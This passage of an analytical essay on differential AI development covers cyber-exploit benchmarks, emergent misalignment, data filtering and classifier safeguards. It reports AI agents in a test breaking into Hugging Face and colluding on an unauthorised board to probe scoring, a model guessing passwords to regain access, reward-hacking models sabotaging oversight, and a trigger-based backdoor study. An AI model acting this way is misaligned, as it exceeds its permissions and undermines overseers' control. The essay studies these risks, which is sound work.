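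- **Compute:** As AI does more of the research, its progress will depend increasingly on who gets computing power. Company leaders and governments could reserve some for protective applications.
- **Demand:** An application nobody uses protects nobody. Better interfaces, a trusted brand and early preparation by public institutions could prevent the kind of delay that affected the locks on nuclear weapons.

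A single developer or charity can do most of this without waiting for others to agree. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on it. That figure is their judgement, and they do not measure how much time any of these methods has gained.

The methods also differ in how precisely they can target one application. Better learning algorithms usually improve many abilities at once, so the essay leaves them out. Even a specialised benchmark can improve abilities other than the one it targets. If training on negotiation also makes a model better at manipulation, the protective and dangerous abilities both arrive sooner, as in the row of the first table where each comes five years earlier. How far developers can separate such abilities is an empirical question.

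Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the tools themselves may be dangerous. Coordination software could help a small group take power and keep it. A system that makes promises more credible would also make threats more credible, and could start a race to extort concessions from opponents.

### Telling protection from danger

Nielsen doubts that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones reliably enough to base funding on the distinction. He has found that well-informed people often think it is obvious which kind a technology is, but give opposite answers from one another.

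In the 1980s, President Reagan proposed a shield to protect the United States from long-range missiles. Each superpower refrained from attacking partly because it expected the other to strike back, and many analysts feared that this seemingly defensive system would make the United States more willing to attack first. The Soviet Union might then have responded rashly. The same equipment could therefore have had different effects, depending on what the two governments believed about each other.

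Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a defence against global warming. In his 2019 paper on vulnerable worlds, Bostrom warned against forms of it that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own. The climate scientist Alan Robock has identified many other risks, including disruption of the Indian monsoon, which a large population depends on for food.

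Superintelligence is the most awkward case, because the 2002 paper that introduced differential technological development classed it as protective. Nielsen suspects that few people would do so now. He wonders whether the classification follows public concern, which was more about nanotechnology in 2002 and is more about AI today. But he also finds it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop adequate defences. Two funders applying the same principle could therefore support opposite things if one followed the 2002 advice and the other followed most current advice.

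A protective technology can also turn out to have harmful side effects that people didn't anticipate. Manufacturers replaced the ammonia in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safer for refrigerator owners. But CFCs were among the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so they later had to be replaced too.

The best reply is to ask a narrower question than whether a technology is defensive in general: would having this technology before that one make a particular harm less likely? This question follows from the approach of Sandbrink and colleagues, who define it by its effect on a specific risk. The answer is clearly yes for developing quantum-resistant encryption before quantum computers. The question is still hard for the missile shield, but answering it means considering how the other side would react. Sandberg also observes that people who disagree about whether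 a technology is good overall often agree about what would make it safer. Nielsen himself accepts that flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety are clear cases, and says the difficulty lies in the long-term effects of new technologies.

This reply is convincing for protections with a direct and testable effect, such as screening DNA orders, but much less so for superintelligence, which would affect almost every other risk in ways nobody can test beforehand. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent evaluators with different backgrounds. This suits a funding programme, which can change its grants each year, but it comes too late for a superintelligence that is already in operation.

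The narrower question also requires somebody to name the harm, which nobody can do for an unanticipated side effect. But some defences cover a whole class of harms. An air filter removes airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet, and a hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from an attack that its security staff did not anticipate. When the danger is unknown, these broad defences are a better investment than a specialised remedy for a harm that may never occur.

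Changing the order also requires two technologies that can arrive at different times. When one capability serves both attack and defence, as finding software flaws does, the developer can't build the defence first. The developer can still choose who gets to use the capability first.

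## Whether side effects can be predicted before a capability exists

A developer who wants to hold back a dangerous capability, or prepare a defence first, needs some idea of what is coming. The developer can try to predict the overall trend, such as how quickly AI systems are getting better at attacking software; a particular ability, such as whether the next model can break into a company's network without help; or behaviour, meaning what a system tends to do with its abilities. Researchers have been fairly good at predicting the direction of trends and poor at predicting when particular abilities would appear. They have only begun to develop a method for predicting behaviour.

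### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described how developers can forecast a language model's steady improvement at predicting the next piece of text as they add computing power, data and parameters. Its success at a particular task may not improve so predictably. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while a version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time and the full model, with 175 billion, 80% of the time.

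Jason Wei and colleagues named the phenomenon later that year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which recounts the dispute, gives examples including multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks.

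In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that abilities may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. If an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

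| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As a model's per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, its score on a test of whole answers barely changes. As per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, the score jumps from 11% to 90%, even if the model was improving steadily throughout.

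If this explanation is right, a forecaster can measure the smooth quantity in small models, extend the curve and convert the result. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) surveys methods of this kind. One measures success finely enough to detect a small model's tiny chance of solving a task. Another trains small models further on the task, which shifts the point at which the ability appears, and fits a curve to the shift. But predictions for specific tasks remain much noisier than predictions of general progress, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). One reason is that later stages of training often bring out abilities that stayed hidden after the main stage, so models trained with similar computing power can perform very differently.

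Harm can rise sharply even when the score improves smoothly. A cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if the attacker completes only nine, so the harm follows the steep column of the table. Small errors in the per-step estimate also become large errors in the predicted success rate for the whole task. For a task with 100 steps, a forecaster who expects 99% reliability per step will predict a success rate of 37%. If the reliability turns out to be 99.5%, the true rate is 61%.

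*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports the strictest test of such a forecast, for a very simple ability. Induction heads are small mechanisms inside a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The researchers used a sign that appears before induction heads to predict when they would form in each training run. They fixed the rules in advance and passed a blind test. To count false alarms, they also set up runs in which induction heads could not form. The sign gave no false alarms in ten such runs on simple artificial languages, but it gave false alarms in all ten runs on a language designed to fool it. A stricter criterion, which combined the sign with others, gave none in either case. The researchers already knew what they were looking for and which sign came before it, and nobody has an equivalent sign for skill at attacking software.

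### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it first to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's skill at attacking software to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is the developer's own account, and outsiders cannot check it without the training data. Even if the account is accurate, ordinary training on code includes plenty of material about security.

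An attacker has to find a flaw in software (a vulnerability) and then build a working way to attack through it (an exploit). A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The new model was also good at exploiting them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

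*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model, no public test was hard enough to measure its ability to build exploits. University researchers produced two harder tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, within about a month.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
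| Open-source programs taken over completely, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended within two hours, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws in a browser engine exploited fully, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

The first two results come from Carlini and colleagues and the last two from Cheng and colleagues. Anthropic ran both models in all four tests, though ExploitBench's developers verified the results on their benchmark.

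The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against well-protected companies.

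On the same test, the average number of steps completed rose gradually, from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview, while the number of finished attacks jumped from zero to three. Anyone tracking only finished attacks would have seen no progress until April.

AISI had also been tracking the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Three months of new evidence thus raised the expected growth in task length over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months using models up to Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months,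 safety researchers find*.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI cannot say exactly by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. AISI says that its fitted curve is not a prediction, so this should not count as a failed forecast. But planners who used the curve as a prediction would have underestimated both models.

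Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extending that trend would have expected this level of skill around November 2026.

Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported serious vulnerabilities at more than three times the 2025 rate. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use, and more searching may explain much of the increase. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, according to curl's maintainers.

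The cyber ability was therefore unintended, according to Anthropic, but it was only partly unanticipated. People following the subject expected models to get better at attacking software, and AISI had been tracking this since 2023. The public evidence did not show how soon models would become good at building exploits. A hospital that had planned to finish its repairs by November would have been right to plan them, but would have finished seven months too late.

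Even forecasts about a single named model are unreliable, because versions with the same name can differ in capability. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated attack, which the first version had never completed, in 3 of 10.

### Emergent misalignment

Behaviour is harder to forecast than skill because researchers have no long series of measurements to extend. The standard example is "emergent misalignment", which Betley's group found by accident when it trained models on code with undisclosed security holes. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version of the study in *Nature*, reports that GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after training on 6,000 such coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans,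 to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

The rate reached about 50% in more capable models, according to Science Media Centre Spain. The researchers chose the questions to bring out such answers, so neither figure estimates the rate in everyday conversation.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by one of Betley's co-authors, Evans (2025) describes further controls besides those with secure code and teaching material. One compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" model, which researchers had trained to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model mostly refused such requests, so its training had not simply removed its safeguards. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. This model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know about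 the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post and so a weak source, describes a preregistered survey in which AI safety experts failed to predict that training on narrow harmful tasks would cause broad misalignment. Some people who had worried about AI for years said afterwards that they had always expected training to generalise in strange ways. They may well have, but a developer could not have used that expectation to work out which dataset to avoid.

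Evans's tentative explanation is that each training step makes the model slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code without saying so. Nothing in the training examples counteracts this.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. They separated GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million components and searched for those that became more active after the harmful training. Ten of them strongly affected misalignment. Turning up the most powerful, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the retrained models removed most of the misalignment. The component sometimes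 gave a warning before misaligned answers showed up in tests, but only after the developer had started the training.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, from the University of Chicago, uses the original model alone to predict which prompts will draw harmful answers after training. The researchers took 822 prompts that could plausibly draw a harmful answer and measured how far the original model's internal activity on each one was from its average activity on the harmful training examples. After training, the closest prompts tended to draw the worst answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the answers perfectly. The method seems less exact for single prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*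 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

This is real progress, but on an easier problem than the one developers face. The method predicts where a harmful dataset will cause damage, and earlier researchers had already found all four training datasets in the Chicago study to be harmful. A developer screening new data first needs to know whether it is harmful, which may not be obvious from reading it. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Evans, describes another study by Evans's team, in which the training data included 90 facts about a person, such as a favourite soup or composer. Each fact was harmless, and a reviewer checking them one at a time would have passed them all, but together they matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him.

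Researchers also disagree about the cause, which affects what a developer should monitor. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a persona present in the model before the narrow training, which suggests monitoring that persona regardless of the training data. The Chicago group rejects this explanation. In its experiments, prompting a model to act evil did not produce the pattern of distances that harmful training produced, and rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average. On that view, a developer has to compare each new dataset with the model it will train.

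Measurements of misalignment are themselves unsettled. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 good examples fully reversed the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick reversal at first, but the effect largely disappeared once the researchers made the good and bad answers similar in length. The rate of misalignment also depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, and two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. A forecast that a model will be "20% misaligned" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the test.

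### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

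METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated separately and reported in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

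Parts of this were foreseeable. Developers have known for years that training can produce systems that chase a score in ways nobody wanted. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game by going in circles to collect points, never finishing the race. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that training which rewarded cheating on real coding tasks made models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The trend in cyber ability suggested that agents could break into a company, and the history of score-chasing suggested that they might pursue a score by illegitimate means. Together, these were grounds for a general warning about testing such agents on a network connected to the outside world, but not for predicting the date, the victim or the cooperation among hundreds of agents.

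OpenAI did not need those details to take precautions. A prediction that agents might attack something outside the test would have been enough to justify checking the test's isolation, and the same check would have covered many other failures.

### A misuse that nobody had considered

Developers sometimes have all the information they need to predict a side effect but don't think about it. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an example from a small American company that used AI to design molecules for medicines. Its software predicted toxicity so that it could avoid harmful molecules. When a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons, its researchers had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold,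 including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction.

The researchers wrote that misuse had never occurred to them before, despite their many years in the field. Yet the misuse required no new ability and no unexpected result of training. A program that can tell which molecules are poisonous can obviously help someone who wants poison, and the researchers saw this as soon as somebody asked them to think about misuse.

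Better forecasting methods would not have helped them. They failed through inattention, which is closer to Merton's point about people who look only at the result they want. The remedy also takes much less work than anything that emergent misalignment calls for. A developer can ask someone from outside the project, preferably someone who knows about weapons or crime, to spend a day working out how to abuse the system.

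### Testing foresight with dated predictions

After an event, people can easily find someone who seems to have predicted it or claim that nobody could have. Forecasters can settle such arguments by writing predictions down beforehand and scoring them afterwards. A useful prediction gives a task, the resources allowed, a date and a probability. For example, on 1 January 2026, one forecaster might have given a 20% chance, and another 60%, that some model would finish AISI's 32-step attack by 30 June in at least one of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each.

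A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A model did finish the attack, so the first forecaster gets a penalty of 0.64 and the second 0.16. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. One question is too few to judge a forecaster, and the list has to include abilities that fail to appear, or whoever gives the highest probabilities will always win. The results also depend on the resources a model is given. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates its trend, and without that limit the latest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a figure.

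Developers are in the best position to do this, because they know what they are about to train. If they wrote a sealed forecast before training and published it after release, it would show whether their staff had predicted a jump like Mythos Preview's. Researchers could test predictions of behaviour in the same way. To test the Chicago group's method fairly, somebody could choose twenty new datasets, some harmless and some not, and ask the group to say before any training which ones would cause misalignment and on which questions.

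Scores of this kind cover only the questions that forecasters asked. Urbina and his colleagues never made a prediction about chemical weapons, so their score would have shown no errors on the subject. Forecasters should therefore also keep a list of serious incidents and check how many their earlier questions covered. If a developer's questions had covered fifteen of the last twenty incidents, it would know that its questions had missed a quarter of them, and it could allow for that in its next release without knowing what the next unforeseen problem would be.

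## Whether a useful capability can be developed without a dangerous one

Selection, the choice of which capabilities to pursue, is possible only if a developer can build the useful ones without the dangerous ones. If both come from the same skill, a developer who builds one also gets the other, and can decide only when to build them and who may use them.

Developers have three ways of trying to separate the two:

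- **Leaving out data:** The developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from them.
- **Leaving out or reversing tasks:** Developers usually train a model on text first and then on tasks, such as fixing bugs. They can omit tasks that teach a dangerous skill, or train the model to do worse at them.
- **Blocking use:** The ability stays in the model, and the developer adds a filter that keeps most users from reaching it.

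The first two methods change what the model can do. The third changes only who can get the model to do it.

### Coding without attacking

Anthropic's 2026 models are a rough natural experiment on the second method, because the company wanted better coding models but tried to limit the cyberattack skills of some of them. In April, about a week after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but it did not describe those techniques. It also called the model a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering.

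Opus 4.7 was better at coding than Opus 4.6 but about as good at attacking software, which at first looks like a successful separation of the two capabilities. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the commentator thezvi, goes through the results in Anthropic's technical report on the model. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.7 scored 73%, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. It built a full exploit for the Firefox browser in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview.

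However, Opus 4.7 made partial progress on the Firefox exploits in 45.2% of attempts, about twice Opus 4.6's 22.8%. CyberGym scores also vary too much for a one-point difference to be meaningful. Rathod (2026), summarising the Mythos Preview results a little earlier, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 67% on the same test. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the experiment reduced Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities without a copy of the model that skipped it.

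Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, gives a clearer comparison. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. The table compares both models with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and the company ran the tests with safeguards switched off.

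| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial progress, in 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: full exploits, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

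OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hint of where a flaw might be. The model has to crash the program through a memory error to score at all, and has to take control of what the program does next to get the top score. Opus 5 found flaws almost exactly as often as Mythos 5 but completed fewer than a third as many exploits. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities but weaker at exploiting them.

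The difference between 4 and 13 is weak evidence on its own, since both models failed to complete an exploit from more than 98% of the starting points. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The Firefox results are more convincing. When Opus 5 made at least partial progress, it finished the exploit 60% of the time, while Mythos 5 did so 98% of the time. But Anthropic also treats partial progress in this test as a sign of skill at finding flaws, which is doubtful because the model starts with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found.

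Finding flaws therefore seems to come with general coding ability. Building an exploit requires further steps, such as getting past the browser's protections and combining several small footholds to take control of the machine. Opus 5 was less reliable at these steps.

Anthropic avoided cyber training for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the ability to build exploits still rose sharply. Opus 5 built six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and it produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2. General improvement accounted for a great deal of this ability, though cyber training might have added more.

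The gap was also smaller in AISI's independent tests. AISI had an early version of Opus 5 attack simulated computer networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 took over a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, on a test that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete. On a harder network with basic defences, which no model has finished, Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but it completed fewer steps on average.

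AISI's test networks have outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, like many real ones. An attacker can often get through them with known methods, so being weak at building new exploits matters less. AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it had access to them. Nobody was actively defending the test networks, as in AISI's test of Mythos Preview.

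### What else could explain the gap

Model size is the most serious confounder. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. A higher price often means a larger model, though it can also reflect demand or efficiency. If Mythos 5 is larger, it may be better at exploits for that reason alone.

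Opus 5 beats the public version of Mythos 5 on several tests of coding and computer use, so it is not weaker at everything. But a small difference in reliability matters most in long tasks. Suppose a Firefox exploit takes ten steps that must all succeed. Opus 5's success rate of 52% then corresponds to 94% reliability on each step, and Mythos 5's 88% to about 99%. A difference of five points per step would produce the whole gap in success rates, even if the two models had equal knowledge of attacks. On the same assumption, Opus 4.8's success rate of 9% corresponds to 78% per step. General progress would then close the gap without any cyber training.

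It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 had cyber training that Opus 5 lacked. Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to be good at cyberattacks. If the same is true of Mythos 5, the decision not to train Opus 5 on cyber tasks can't explain why it is behind. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes the model's weakness at cyberattacks partly to that decision. This is plausible, but the published results cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

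Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic also did not optimise for cyber tasks, shows how much general ability matters. It completed no exploits on ExploitBench and only 3.3% of the attack scenarios on CyScenarioBench. Among three models that Anthropic says it did not train to carry out attacks, the number of complete exploits ranged from 0 to 99, a much larger gap than the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

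The gap has at least persisted. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it reported that the new model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. So a developer can sell a very good coding model that is worse at building exploits than the best model available. But Opus 5 is already far more dangerous in this respect than the coding model it replaced.

### Leaving out knowledge of biology

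Useful capabilities are easier to separate from dangerous ones in biology than in software security, because some of the danger in biology lies in particular facts. A model can find a software flaw by studying the code in front of it, but it can't work out by general reasoning which mutations appeared in a certain virus experiment, so it has to read about them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering a language model's training text could keep such facts out of the model. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One learned from the unfiltered text, and the others from filtered versions of it.

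The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms typical of dual-use biology and flagged those with at least two, about 8% of the collection. The second used a small language model to pick out the flagged documents that were really about the dangerous subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed everything the first had flagged.

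The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about topics related to biological weapons. The questions are fairly harmless and stand in for more dangerous knowledge. They were also easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer would get 46% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

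In that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension or academic subjects outside biology. They still lacked the knowledge after researchers deliberately trained them on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods that suppress knowledge after training failed with less than a tenth as much. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot stop anyone from retraining them.

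The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA sequences, took a similar approach. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. Evo 2 can still work with the genomes of many other organisms, but it performs poorly on the excluded viruses. The excluded group is easy to define because every genome in a database is labeled with the organism it comes from. Ordinary text has no such label, so O'Brien and colleagues had to use its vocabulary and meaning to guess which text to exclude.

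In the last part of training, the word search flagged about 9% of documents, but the second stage classified nearly half of those as acceptable. A developer who relies on the word search alone therefore discards a lot of ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss, though they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

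Filtering also fails if the model can look up what it has not learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully. A model that can search the web may therefore regain much of the missing knowledge if it is public, although a person could search for it too, so the model may add little. People who have a model's parameters can sometimes recover abilities that its developer removed.

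The models in the experiment were small, could not hold a conversation, and scored below other open-weight models of similar size. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related ones, and the experiment does not show how well filtering would work on frontier models. The tests also measured knowledge, not the practical laboratory skill a person needs to make a weapon. Filtering might therefore remove more or less of the danger than the test scores suggest.

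Filtering training data seems to work less well for preventing bad behaviour than for keeping out factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that filtered out toxic and harmful text, and both found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that answering a virology question takes precise information found in only a few documents, whereas being rude or going along with a harmful request does not. They also suggest that a model may have to know what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it. Their experiment did not test this hypothesis directly.

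### Blocking an ability that remains

If a developer cannot remove a dangerous ability without losing a useful one, it can keep both and restrict who uses them. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5 and at first let only a small number of trusted partners use it.

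The safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and responses. When they flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model to imitate Fable 5), a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Opus 5 has a similar arrangement with two stages. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps determine whether to block it.

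Screening requests with a classifier separates users rather than abilities, and many of the users it stops have done nothing wrong. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 comes from someone planning harm, and the classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 dangerous ones and about 20,000 legitimate ones. Making the classifier less strict would block fewer legitimate requests but let more dangerous ones through.

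Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but it thought that misuse could be catastrophic, and the blocks allowed it to release the model for other kinds of work.

ARY News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with new Opus safeguards* reports that the company expected its safeguards to activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average doesn't show how unevenly the safeguards affect different users. A novelist may never trigger a classifier, while at launch a biologist would have triggered one with almost every work question. If the blocked biologist was trying to develop a treatment, the safeguard delayed one of the benefits that people who want to build soon are counting on.

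Users lose less from a block when the blocked request is sent to another model, because they still get an answer. How much they lose depends on how much less capable that model is. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to it instead of to Opus 4.8, so users lost less from the same block.

Developers can also choose more precisely which uses to block. Opus 5 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is what programmers write, but blocks them from looking for flaws in compiled programs, which are what most people receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Anthropic expects Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The distinction makes sense for a company's private software but not for open-source software, whose code attackers can read as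 easily as its maintainers can.

Fable 5 also had safeguards against some requests about developing frontier AI models, and Anthropic at first hid these safeguards from users. In a statement quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer legitimate requests. The company later decided that hiding the safeguards had been the wrong choice and made them visible. Users who don't know that a safeguard has changed their answer can't report the mistake or look for help elsewhere.

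Outside contractors who tested Opus 5 for Anthropic found its safeguards hard to get around. One firm completed a single harmful task in about 100 hours of trying, with a method that Anthropic does not expect to work readily on other tasks. A second firm tried for about 16 hours without success, and a third ran an automated attacker that also failed. These results are encouraging, but a patient attacker can spend far more than 100 hours.

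Blocking has two further weaknesses that removing an ability would not have. It works only while the developer controls the model, so it offers no protection if someone steals the parameters, and it cannot be used for an open-weight release. The model may also use the ability without anyone asking it to. While Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Opus 5, the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords so that it could finish its task. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

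O'Brien and colleagues propose combining removal with restricted access. A developer could train a model without the dangerous facts, keep those facts in a separate database, and let only trusted users connect the two. A stolen copy of the model would then not contain the facts. This could suit virology, but general coding skill cannot be moved into a separate database.

### Which abilities can be separated

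An ability is easiest to leave out when it depends on specific facts that appear in relatively few documents and that the useful work does not need. Knowledge of the viruses excluded from Evo 2's training data is a good example. General skills such as reading code or planning a long task are harder to leave out, because every good training example for the useful ability also teaches the dangerous one. Building exploits is an intermediate case because it relies on general skill but also on techniques that a developer could choose not to teach. The Anthropic results are consistent with that choice delaying the ability by at least a few months.

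All of these methods also work only if someone has already identified the danger. O'Brien and colleagues could write a filter because biologists had already listed the worrying topics. If nobody has anticipated a side effect, a developer doesn't know which documents to remove or which requests to block. Limiting a model's general ability would guard against some unknown dangers, but the developer would also lose the benefits of that ability.

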